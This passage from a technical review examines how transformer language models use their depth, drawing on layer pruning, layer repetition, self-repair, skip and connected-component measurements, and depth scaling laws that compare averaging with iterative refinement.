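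To distinguish between the two explanations, they had the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU too. The scores again stayed flat at first, which is evidence against accumulated errors. The immediate decline on HellaSwag is also evidence against them, because the model only has to choose between given endings. But a model can more easily reach the right answer through flawed reasoning when the question is multiple-choice than when it requires a number, so the MMLU result doesn't rule out accumulated errors on GSM8K.

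GSM8K, a mathematics test, is the only test that proved fragile under both pruning and rearrangement. The studies disagree about which other tasks are fragile. Sun and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a semantic task that tolerates rearrangement, while Gromov and colleagues treat it as a reasoning task that tolerates no pruning. When layers of Llama 2 7B were run in parallel, MMLU scores collapsed first and HellaSwag scores declined gradually, the reverse of the pruning result. These findings may not conflict, because the models and interventions differ, but they don't support a general rule that such changes damage reasoning and spare knowledge.

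Sun and colleagues cite ShortGPT, a pruning method from 2024, as further evidence that many layers are expendable. But pruning can also damage knowledge. In *Shortened LLaMA* (2024), which they also discuss, pruned models did worse on factual questions and long answers, and retraining did not fully repair this.

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers other than the last. Scores fell quickly towards chance without healing, the short training run after deletion, but with it they nearly matched the scores from choosing the block more carefully. Since such a short run can hardly have taught the model much, they conclude that it mainly repaired the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut. Scores measured without healing can therefore exaggerate how much a model needs a layer's computation.

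### Running the same layers twice

Running a layer twice is another test. If three layers each halve the remaining error, repeating one of them cuts the final error from 0.125 to 0.0625. If each adds a fixed third of the answer, a repeat overshoots and leaves an error of 0.333 instead of none. A benefit from repetition would therefore suggest that a layer responds to what earlier layers and its own first pass have already done.

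Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, searched for such benefits in the 80-layer Qwen2-72B by trying all 3,240 ways of repeating one contiguous stretch of layers, without changing any weights. To score the versions quickly, he used 16 hard arithmetic questions, which the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and a set of questions about people's emotions. The best version ran layers 45 to 51 (counting from 0) twice.

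Ng applied this change to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard whose tests he had not used in the search. Five of the six scores improved, by 0.3% to 17.7% of their previous values, and the sixth fell by 2%. The largest gain was on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Repeating a single middle layer almost always made the model worse. From this, Ng concluded that the seven layers form a circuit whose steps work only as a complete sequence, rather than each refining the same estimate.

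His follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), weakens that conclusion. He searched the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B for blocks worth repeating and retested the best candidates on larger sets of questions. Repeating blocks in the middle of the model helped again, but repeating layer 33 alone produced 87% of the combined gain from repeating all of layers 26 to 33. This fits refinement better than a sequence of steps that only works as a whole. It might also mean that layer 33 originally added too little to the residual stream and that repeating it only increased the amount. Doubling the layer's original contribution without running it again would distinguish these explanations.

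Repeating layers does not reliably help, and the layers worth repeating differ between studies. Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two and three times and never beat the intact model. When Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers, benchmark scores improved for blocks at 80–90% of the depth. In Qwen2-72B, however, repeating almost any of the last 20 layers hurt arithmetic. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated only attention sublayers, and repeating the earliest ones often gave a large improvement. It's hard to infer a common structure from such varied results, particularly since anyone who tries thousands of arrangements will find some that help.

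### How self-repair hides a layer's contribution

A layer can matter a great deal in the intact model and still appear unimportant when it is removed. McGrath and colleagues showed this by measuring each layer's importance in two ways, using factual prompts that a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model could complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

Their first measure was a sublayer's direct effect. They applied the model's final output step to that sublayer's output alone, with the normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact run, and recorded the logit of the token that the model ranked first. Their second measure was how far the same logit fell when they replaced the sublayer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and let the rest of the model run.

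Deleting a layer should change the output by more than the layer's direct contribution, because the deletion also deprives later layers of input that they may need. For most layers and prompts the change was smaller, because later layers compensated for the deletion, an effect called self-repair. The two measures were well correlated only in the late layers.

Part of the compensation came from later attention layers. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of one layer, a particular later attention layer typically increased its contribution to the logit, as layer 20 did for layer 18, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout or random layer skipping, so a model can develop this backup without being trained to work with missing parts.

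Late MLPs accounted for another part of the compensation. Many of them lower the logit of the leading token, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has contributed less. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the logit for "baseball" and a later MLP subtracts 1.5. If the attention layer is deleted and the MLP therefore subtracts nothing, the logit falls by only 2.5, although the layer's direct effect was 4. The drop is smaller because the MLP no longer cancels part of the attention layer's output, not because another component has taken over the layer's task.

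The final normalisation also helps offset the effect of a deletion. For example, suppose one head adds 2 to a logit and the rest of the model adds 9. If deleting the head shortens the final residual stream by 10%, the normalisation scales up what remains by a ninth, so the 9 becomes 10. The logit falls from 11 to 10, half the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

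Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on general training text and after deleting single heads, so it isn't limited to factual prompts or the deletion of whole layers. They also traced the cancelling by MLPs to a small set of neurons that differs from prompt to prompt. Researchers therefore can't isolate a head's effect from its backup by switching off a fixed list of neurons. Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative refinement as a speculative explanation, since it would produce self-repair automatically.

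Self-repair therefore makes deletion experiments underestimate what a component does in the intact model, while the mismatch that healing removes makes them overestimate it. These biases may not cancel, and their sizes probably differ from layer to layer. A small deletion effect could mean that the layer added little to the residual stream, that other layers had already supplied the same information, or that later layers compensated for the deletion. Measuring the direct effect too can reveal this compensation, because a large direct effect with only a small fall in the logit requires some form of self-repair.

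Despite these reactions, McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as loosely coupled, because most later attention layers contributed about as much to the logit as before. But they tracked the logit of only one token. A later layer could change most of what it writes without affecting that logit, and they would not have detected it.

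## How far later layers depend on earlier ones

To test dependence directly, Csordás and colleagues compared the whole writes of later layers in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran each prompt twice, once on the intact model and once without layer $s$, and recorded what every later layer wrote. With $\tilde{h}$ for the stream in the altered run, the effect of layer $s$ on a later layer $l$ is

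$$\frac{\| g_l(\tilde{h}_{l-1}) - g_l(h_{l-1}) \|}{\| g_l(h_{l-1}) \|}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ writes the same vector whether or not layer $s$ has run, and 1 means that the change is as large as the vector itself. The prompts were ten math problems from GSM8K. The score for each pair of layers is the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model might need a deep computation at only a few tokens.

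### Effects on later layers and later tokens

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on what later layers wrote, and skipping one in the second half had a much smaller one. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's next-token probabilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the layers in the second half do important work, but mostly independently of each other.

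They then tested the effect on later tokens, which a layer's output can reach only through attention. They skipped a layer at a chosen position and all earlier ones, and measured changes only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. What these layers write at a token seems to be used almost entirely for the prediction at that token.

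Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because heads in 70 later layers can read what layer 10 writes, while only ten layers come after layer 70. This would produce a gradual decline, but the measured effect falls off around the middle layers.

Later layers can depend on an earlier layer even if it has only a small effect on each of them. Suppose that each layer closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the residual stream and its target. If one layer is missing, the gap after it is 11% larger, so every later layer writes 11% more. The layers would look nearly independent on a map of pairwise effects, but 40 later layers would together make up 98.5% of the missing write. Skipping the layer would then hardly change the output. In Llama, skipping a late layer did change the output, which fits independent writes better than this kind of refinement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the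 output measure is also a maximum and may reflect a few unusual tokens.

The skip test lets changes spread from layer to layer, so Csordás and colleagues looked for direct links by removing one layer's write from the input of a single later layer and leaving everything else alone. They found strong links between scattered pairs of layers, and the two layers in a pair were often far apart. Some links ran between tokens, as in an induction head.

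Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used similar interventions, mainly on Qwen3 models, and found that later computation depended most on components in the middle layers. They also built word sequences that follow the same pattern in two vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained probes to recognise the pattern from what a layer writes in one vocabulary, then tested them on the other. The probes did best in the middle layers, where the words were harder to identify. This is consistent with the middle layers turning particular words into a more general result for later layers to use, although a probe alone can't show that they use it.

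### The change near mid-depth

Several other measurements on Llama 3.1 70B change at about the same depth. The size of a layer's contribution relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few. The drop is steepest for attention.

The direction of the writes also changes with depth. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each write and the residual stream it is added to. A negative cosine means the layer partly erases what is already in the stream, and a positive one means the layer strengthens it. The cosine is briefly positive in the lowest layers, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive around the middle and mostly stays positive through the second half. The logit lens's predictions start to approach the model's final prediction at roughly the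 point where the sign changes.

Adding vectors automatically produces some of these patterns, so measurements of the stream need careful interpretation. If every layer adds a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others, the stream's length after $l$ layers is proportional to $\sqrt{l}$. After 40 layers, the next layer's vector is 16% as long as the stream, and after 80 layers it is 11% as long, even though no layer has become less active.

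Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out what this does to measures of similarity. They score how alike the streams at layers $l$ and $m$ are on a scale from 0 to 1, and combine the scores for all pairs of layers into one number:

$$D = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{l<m} \text{sim}(l, m)}$$

$D$ is $L$ if the streams have nothing in common and 1 if they are all alike. When each layer adds something entirely new, $\text{sim}(l, m)$ is $l/m$, since the later stream still contains everything in the earlier one. The formula then gives

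$$D = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is below 2 for any number of layers. An 80-layer model in which no layer repeated another would score 1.98.

Gahtan and colleagues tested sixteen language models, and those with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Models with random weights had similarly low scores relative to their depth. Most trained models scored somewhat below the formula's value, largely because their layers' writes resemble one another. The researchers therefore warn against reading a low score as a count of the layers a model uses.

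Accumulation would cause a gradual decline, so it can't explain the sudden drop midway through Llama's layers. But it does affect the skip test, because later layers may barely respond to a write that is small compared with the residual stream.

How weak the second half of the model is also depends on how the model was trained. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their depth more effectively when training starts with a shallow model and gradually inserts layers in the middle.

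A break at mid-depth is common but not universal, even among models of one family. Csordás and colleagues found it in much the same form in the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in a weaker form in the two smaller Qwen 3 models, and the published version of their paper adds the OLMo 2 family. But Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and its early layers contribute less than its late ones. Its lower layers seem not to build on one another's results from earlier tokens. They add information to the residual stream, and the model starts to combine it across tokens only at around layer 40, where a single layer moves most of it at once. As in the other models, the late layers have little effect on future predictions.

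### Deeper models and harder questions

If models solved problems step by step across their layers, questions with more steps should involve later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

This depth score did not rise with the number of factual steps needed to answer questions from MQuAKE, or with the graded difficulty of problems from MATH. Both tests used 20 examples per level.

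A second test replaced one token's stream at one layer with an average, uninformative vector. If the answer doesn't change, the model has finished using that token by that layer. Llama 3.1 8B used all the numbers in an arithmetic problem until about the middle of the model, and it didn't use the numbers in later operations for longer than the others. If it had worked through the operations in order, it should have used the later numbers at later layers.

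They also asked whether a deeper model computes things that a shallow one does not. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream at each layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from the residual stream at each layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of the small model and layer 24 of the large one. They infer that the large model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

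This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only one pair of models. The maps also compare accumulated streams, so a new result that occupied only a few directions would hardly affect the error. Depth does seem to help, because across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth is meant to be the number of sequential steps a model really uses. They estimated it by the layer at which one of three things happens: the cosine similarity between writes and the residual stream turns positive, the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, or those two predictions share more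 than 30% of their top five tokens. The table gives the results on GSM8K as a share of each model's layers. The two smaller models are specialised for mathematics.

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
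| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth grows with the number of layers but stays a roughly constant share of it. They found no increase in effective depth in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which suggests that these models gain from the extra tokens rather than from deeper computation at each one. The share also did not rise consistently from everyday text (HellaSwag) to school mathematics to competition problems.

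But the three criteria's results differ by up to 46 percentage points for the same model, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens criteria are unstable. For one 28-layer reasoning model, the KL criterion put the effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. All three criteria also detect a change in the residual stream without counting steps, so a model could run a long chain of steps after the change or a short one before it.

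A more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gave a different answer. It used short stories about families, each with an exact number of steps and a single-token answer. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The longest stories in the main test had ten steps.

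Small pretrained models showed little sign of adapting. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. This is limited evidence of adaptation, because a harder question may leave the right answer with a smaller lead, so that it reaches first place later even if every layer does the same work.

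Curth and colleagues also used activation patching, which doesn't depend on reading out the answer. They changed one family relation in a story and then restored the original vector at a single token and layer. In longer stories, information about the relation generally moved to other tokens at earlier layers. So the models seem to use more layers for longer chains by starting earlier, and a test that measures only activity in later layers would miss this.

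Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues found no difference because the latter's tasks were less controlled and their measures averaged over many tokens. That seems plausible, since most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict however hard the problem is. The same objection applies to the depth scores on MQuAKE and MATH. When Curth and colleagues measured write sizes and cosines on their own stories, they found the same general trends as Csordás and colleagues, with only small and inconsistent differences between short and long chains.

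Fine-tuning made the adaptation clearer. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the right answer appeared later for longer chains. When they made only small changes to the attention weights, it appeared at about the same depth for all chains, though the models still used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain was long. The fully retrained models' perplexity on ordinary text rose above 1,000, and they did worse on chains longer than those in training. The layers that a general model needs for ordinary language may not be available to process longer chains.

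Similarly, small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. But fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect on individual problems. A transformer can therefore learn to adjust its depth to the problem, but ordinary pretraining seems to teach it to do so only slightly.

### How far back a layer reads

Instead of removing one layer's write, a researcher can let each layer read only the sum of what the $k$ layers before it wrote. The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ that leaves the model's output qualitatively unchanged. With a horizon of 1, everything the model computes would have to pass through every layer, as in an extreme pipeline. If some routes lead straight from the embedding to the last layer, the horizon must equal the model's depth. A short horizon would therefore be evidence against the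 ensemble view.

In the 48-layer GPT-2, the average loss falls smoothly as the horizon lengthens, from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons to 3.14 with the full stream (a perplexity of about 8,000 falling to 23). It falls fastest between horizons of 10 and 25 layers. The layers therefore depend on writes from well beyond their immediate neighbours, with no sharp cut-off after which older writes stop mattering.

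The curve is confounded because a longer horizon restricts fewer layers. With a horizon of 25, for example, the first 25 layers still read every earlier write. The loss would therefore fall as the horizon grows even if old writes mattered as much as recent ones. Restricting only the layers from 20 upwards, and testing only horizons up to 20, would remove this problem but would not test the lower layers.

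A long horizon isn't evidence for the ensemble view either. In the example where each layer halves the remaining error, the first two layers bring the stream to 0.75 and the third adds 0.125. If the third layer could read only the second layer's write of 0.25, it would add 0.375 instead. Each layer needs the whole running total to refine it, so the horizon is long even though every layer depends on the ones before it.

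### What layers produce only together

The skip test and the horizon both measure the effect of taking something away from the stream. Kim and Lim instead isolate the part of the result that layers produce only when they run together. Let $F^S(h)$ be the result of sending a stream $h$ through only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order. For two consecutive layers there are four cases:

$$F^{\emptyset} = h$$
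$$F^{\{1\}} = h + g_1(h)$$
$$F^{\{2\}} = h + g_2(h)$$
$$F^{\{1,2\}} = h + g_1(h) + g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big)$$

To find what the pair adds beyond its members, take the result of running both layers and subtract the result of running each one alone. This subtracts the original stream once too often, so add it back:

$$U_{\{1,2\}} = F^{\{1,2\}} - F^{\{1\}} - F^{\{2\}} + F^{\emptyset} = g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big) - g_2(h)$$

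What remains is $\delta_{12}$, the change that the first layer causes in the second layer's write. The advantage of writing it as a sum over sets is that it extends to any group of layers $T$:

$$U_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|} F^S(h)$$

For three layers, this means taking the result of all three, subtracting the results for the three pairs, adding the results for the three single layers, and subtracting the original stream. $U_T$, the group's connected component, is the part of its joint effect that no smaller subset produces. The group's order is the number of layers in it.

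Everything in this sum cancels except writes by the last layer of the group, computed from different inputs. Kim and Lim therefore divide the length of $U_T$ by the length of the last layer's actual write when all the others have run:

$$\hat{U}_T = \frac{\|U_T\|}{\|g_{\text{last}}(F^{T \setminus \{\text{last}\}}(h))\|}$$

For two layers that each halve an error, let the stream hold the error itself, starting at 1. Both layers together leave 0.25, either one alone leaves 0.5, and neither leaves 1, so

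$$U_{\{1,2\}} = 0.25 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 1 = 0.25$$

The second layer takes the error from 0.5 to 0.25, so its actual write is −0.25 and $\hat{U}$ is 1. For three such layers, the connected component is −0.125, which again equals the last layer's write. If each layer instead adds a fixed third of the answer, the connected component is zero.

### Connected components in trained models

Kim and Lim computed $\hat{U}$ for all groups of two to six adjacent layers in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, whose developers have released versions saved during training. The table shows the geometric mean over depth for two 32-layer models. The first Pythia version has random weights, and the first Amber version is the earliest one released.

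| Layers in group | Pythia-6.9B, first version | Pythia-6.9B, last version | Amber-7B, first version | Amber-7B, last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The component grew by at least 62% in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-1.4B, the growth became clear only after about 2 billion tokens of training. Training therefore makes neighbouring layers depend more on one another, and most of the change is in larger groups.

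The values do not reveal what kind of dependence this is. Three layers that merely refine one estimate by halving its error already reach 1, and so could three distinct stages. The step size matters, though. If each layer closes a fraction $a$ of the remaining error, then for a group of $k$ layers

$$\hat{U} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{k-1}$$

With $a = 0.1$, this gives 0.11 for two layers and about 0.00002 for six. If the layers refine in small steps, the value should therefore fall nearly to zero for larger groups, but in the trained Pythia model it rises.

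Part of this rise may be an artefact. For six layers, the sum contains 32 versions of the last layer's write, and 31 of them come from streams that skipped at least one layer. Such streams never occurred in training. If they made the last layer write 32 unrelated vectors of equal length, $\hat{U}$ would be $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, without any organised computation across the six layers. A weaker form of this effect would also raise $\hat{U}$ most in the largest groups.

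To test whether the components matter to the model, Kim and Lim subtracted $U_T$ from the stream just after the last layer of the group and let the remaining layers run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Removing the connected component did more damage in all 35 cases. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B, where removing the component multiplied perplexity by 1.8 for groups of three layers and 1.1 for groups of four, compared with 1.05 and 1.04 for the random vector.

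However, a random vector is a lenient comparison. The residual stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector will mostly miss the directions that later layers read. Removing a same-sized piece of what a layer ordinarily writes to the stream would be a harder test, because it might do as much damage as removing the connected component.

The damage figures for Pythia-6.9B also vary erratically, from 6.6 for two layers to 809 for three and 63 for four, which suggests that a few groups of layers dominate them. For two layers, subtracting $U$ leaves $h + g_1(h) + g_2(h)$, which is the same as running the pair in parallel. Calvo González and colleagues ran 13 pairs of layers in Llama 2 7B in parallel at once, and perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.5. Subtracting $U$ for one pair at a time multiplied perplexity by 2.3 in Amber-7B and 6.6 in Pythia-6.9B. These results come from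 different models and also cover different layers, because Calvo González and colleagues left the first few layers in sequence.

The strongest dependence appears at different depths for different group sizes. For groups of four, the highest scores were in the lower layers of all the Pythia models and OLMo, for example in layers 3 to 6 of Pythia-6.9B. Deleting those layers raised the model's perplexity from 19 to more than 8,000, whereas deleting layers 22 to 25, the block with the lowest score, raised it to 40. In Amber, the highest score was near the top, in layers 27 to 30, but deleting those layers was hardly worse than deleting the block with the lowest score. For pairs, the highest score was close to the top in five of the seven models.

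### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Csordás and colleagues describe the layers in the upper half of a model as mostly independent, while Kim and Lim conclude that deep models do more than accumulate independent refinements. Both groups measure the same quantity for neighbouring layers, because the skip effect of one layer on the next is $\|\delta_{12}\|$ divided by the length of the second layer's write, which is $\hat{U}$ for a pair. The only difference is that Csordás and colleagues report the maximum over tokens and Kim and Lim report an average.

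The averages limit how independent the layers in the upper half can be. In Pythia-6.9B, the geometric mean over all pairs of neighbouring layers is 0.54. If the mean for the upper half were 0.1, the mean for the lower half would have to be about 2.9, so removing a typical lower layer's predecessor would change that layer's write by almost three times the write's own length. It is more likely that neighbouring layers in the upper half of this model also depend on each other substantially.

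The papers also differ in other ways, which may explain most of their apparent conflict. Kim and Lim tested only adjacent layers, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on all later ones. A layer could strongly affect the next one but have little effect on a layer twenty layers later. The clearest result from Csordás and colleagues concerns later tokens, which Kim and Lim did not examine separately. Csordás and colleagues also used newer models and math problems, while Kim and Lim used older models and Wikipedia text.

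The last few layers may account for some of the remaining discrepancy. Csordás and colleagues found that writes grow again there and that a few layers at the very top still affect later tokens. Most of Kim and Lim's highest-scoring pairs, such as layers 29 and 30 of Amber's 32, are in that region. The real disagreement would then be about the layers between the middle of the model and the last few. Resolving it would require plotting $\hat{U}$ for pairs against depth in Llama 3.1 and Pythia on the same text. A low value in those layers would support independence only if their writes were large enough to change neighbouring layers' inputs appreciably.

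## Whether extra layers reduce error by averaging

Deleting a layer tests a model in a state it wasn't trained in. Comparing models trained with different numbers of layers avoids that problem, because each model is tested with the same layers it had in training. Liu and colleagues combined such a comparison with measurements of the residual stream. They concluded that most layers of a language model do similar work, and that adding layers lowers the loss mainly because the layers' errors cancel.

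### Three ways to use more layers

Liu and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In compositional assembly, each layer builds a new level of abstraction on the one below, as in a pipeline of distinct stages. In procedural assembly, a form of iterative refinement, the layers move the stream along a smooth path, and a deeper model follows the same path in smaller steps. In ensemble averaging, each layer estimates the whole transformation from input to output and adds a small share of its estimate.

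Under compositional assembly, easy tokens should need few layers, so their streams should stop changing early. In the other two regimes, nearly every token's stream should keep changing through the middle layers, and each change should be smaller in a deeper model.

To test this, Liu and colleagues ran Pythia models on about two million tokens of web text and measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers between them turned it by fairly even amounts, roughly 26 degrees each. For the other 0.4%, the stream mostly stopped changing early, and the tokens they checked from this group were the first in their documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to $1/L$, where $L$ is the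 number of layers.

The measured angle roughly halved when the depth doubled. Simple accumulation would not produce this relation, because with writes of equal length at right angles to one another, the average angle would fall by only 29%.

The angles are good evidence against the idea that every layer adds a new level of abstraction. They are weaker evidence against sequential computation in general, because an angle measures how much a layer changes the stream, not what the change accomplishes. A sequence of quite different steps could also turn the stream by 26 degrees each time.

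Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the writes of neighbouring layers to distinguish the two remaining regimes. On a smooth path, consecutive steps should point in similar directions. The angles were large, so neighbouring writes had little in common. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, although OPT's last layer turned the stream less.

Weak correlation is a problem for averaging too, since layers that estimate the same thing should make writes that point partly in the same direction. But this shared part can be small in each write and still be the larger part of their sum. Suppose 22 middle layers make writes of equal length, and any two writes have a cosine of 0.1. In a single write, the part that differs between layers is three times as long as the shared part. In the sum of all 22, the shared part is about 1.6 times as long as the rest, because the differences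 partly cancel. If the cosine were zero, there would be no shared part to average, and the layers would be adding different things.

### From the error of one layer to the loss

The regimes also predict how fast the loss should fall with depth. In ensemble averaging, each of $L$ layers supplies $1/L$ of the answer, so its error is also proportional to $1/L$. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

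$$\text{total error} \propto \sqrt{L \times \frac{1}{L^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}$$

If 100 layers each make an error of 0.01, the total error is 0.1, not 1. The loss is lowest when the final stream is exactly right, so near that point it rises with the square of the error. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore proportional to $1/L$.

On a smooth path, each layer covers a step of length $1/L$ and treats the direction of travel as constant during the step. The true direction changes by an amount proportional to $1/L$ in that time, so the layer misses its target by about $1/L \times 1/L = 1/L^2$. Independent errors of this size add up to

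$$\sqrt{L \times \frac{1}{L^4}} = \frac{1}{L^{3/2}}$$

and squaring gives a loss term proportional to $1/L^3$. If the errors all point the same way, as they can when a path keeps bending in one direction, the total error is $1/L$ and the loss term is $1/L^2$.

Both refinement results assume that training has found the best possible step for each layer. Until it has, each layer also makes a training error proportional to its step length, $1/L$. If these errors are independent, they combine in the same way as errors in an average.

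| Regime | Error of one layer | Total error | Depth term in the loss | Depth term after doubling $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, independent errors | $1/L$ | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | $1/L$ | One half |
| Smooth refinement, undertrained, independent errors | $1/L$ | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | $1/L$ | One half |
| Smooth refinement, converged, aligned errors | $1/L^2$ | $1/L$ | $1/L^2$ | One quarter |
| Smooth refinement, converged, independent errors | $1/L^2$ | $1/L^{3/2}$ | $1/L^3$ | One eighth |

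Compositional assembly has no general exponent, because the gain from another level depends on how much of the data requires it.

### The fit to the Chinchilla models

To find the exponent for real language models, Liu and colleagues used losses reconstructed from the Chinchilla study, which had trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They assumed that width $m$, depth $L$ and the number of training tokens $D$ each contribute a separate term:

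$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{loss}_0$$

The last term is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model with unlimited data. They dropped the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, and fitted the seven unknowns to the other 203. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, the width exponent 0.98 ± 0.08 and the data exponent 0.30 ± 0.01. Counting only the layers between the first and the last changed the depth exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2.

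An exponent of 1 is well within this range, and 3 is six standard errors away. The formula also predicts losses on points left out of the fit with an average error of 0.4%. But the precision of the depth exponent is unclear. When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data, the exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, a fifteenth of the original standard error. At least one of these uncertainty estimates must be misleading.

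The effects of width and depth are also hard to separate, because designers usually increase both together. In the Chinchilla models, depth $L$ grows roughly as $m^{0.67}$, where $m$ is width, so a term proportional to $1/m$ looks much like one proportional to $1/L^{1.5}$. Only models that depart from this trend help distinguish the two terms in the fit.

An indirect check supports the lower exponent. The number of parameters $N$ is roughly proportional to $m^2L$. If the width and depth exponents are both 1, the best design increases width and depth in proportion, and both loss terms fall as $N^{-1/3}$, close to the exponent of 0.34 in the original Chinchilla analysis. A depth exponent of 3 would instead give $N^{-3/7}$, an exponent of 0.43. However, the check assumes that the models had the best shape for their size, but their depth grew more slowly than their width rather than in proportion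 to it.

### Students that imitate a deeper teacher

Undertrained refinement and averaging predict the same exponent, so Liu and colleagues studied small networks whose target computation they could choose. A teacher network with 128 residual layers produced probabilities over 128 outputs, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to match them. The networks had MLPs but no attention. Teacher and students had the same width, so a student could fail to match the teacher only because of its depth or its training.

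Some teachers used the same weights in every layer, so their streams followed a smooth path. Others had independent random weights in each layer, so their streams moved more like a random walk. Students of the teachers with independent weights had a depth exponent close to 1 throughout. As in Pythia, each layer of these students changed the stream by a similar amount, which shrank as $1/L$, and the changes made by neighbouring layers were nearly at right angles.

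Students of the smooth teachers reached an exponent of 3, but only when training converged. Early in training, the exponent was near 1. It also stayed near 1 when the teacher's probabilities were sharply peaked on a few outputs. The loss of those students was still falling when training ended, even in runs of 80,000 steps.

Changing the students' design gave the most direct evidence that the two groups used their layers differently. Each redesigned layer first took a half-step, then computed its full step from the midpoint, which is a standard way to follow a smooth curve more accurately. For smooth teachers, the exponent rose to about 4, though theory predicted 5. For random-walk teachers, it stayed near 1, because following a path more accurately does not help a student that is averaging. Making the same change to a real language model would be a good test of what its layers do.

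The correlation between neighbouring writes distinguished the two groups less clearly. It was stronger in students of smooth teachers, as expected, but even those students' writes were far from parallel. The large angles in Pythia therefore do not rule out refinement on their own.

### Other routes to the same exponent

Liu and colleagues think refinement is unlikely in language models because it should give an exponent of 3 once training converges. But the Chinchilla models may not have converged in the relevant sense. Next-token probabilities are often sharply peaked, and peaked targets slowed the toy students' training so much that refinement looked like averaging. The separate term for training data does not solve this problem if deeper models need more training to use their extra layers well.

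A pipeline could also produce the exponent. Suppose a model handles a token correctly only if it has enough layers for the chain of steps that token requires, and the share of tokens needing more than $L$ steps is proportional to $1/L$. The average loss would then contain a term proportional to $1/L$, even without any errors cancelling. Nobody has shown that text has this property, but it cannot be ruled out from the loss curve alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the loss formula from first principles and that other mechanisms could match their results.

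The loss is also an average over tokens, which can hide rare sequential computation. If extra layers cut the loss from 4 to 1 at one token in a hundred, the average falls by only 0.03. The conclusion about averaging therefore applies to most next-token prediction, and it does not rule out groups of layers with different tasks.

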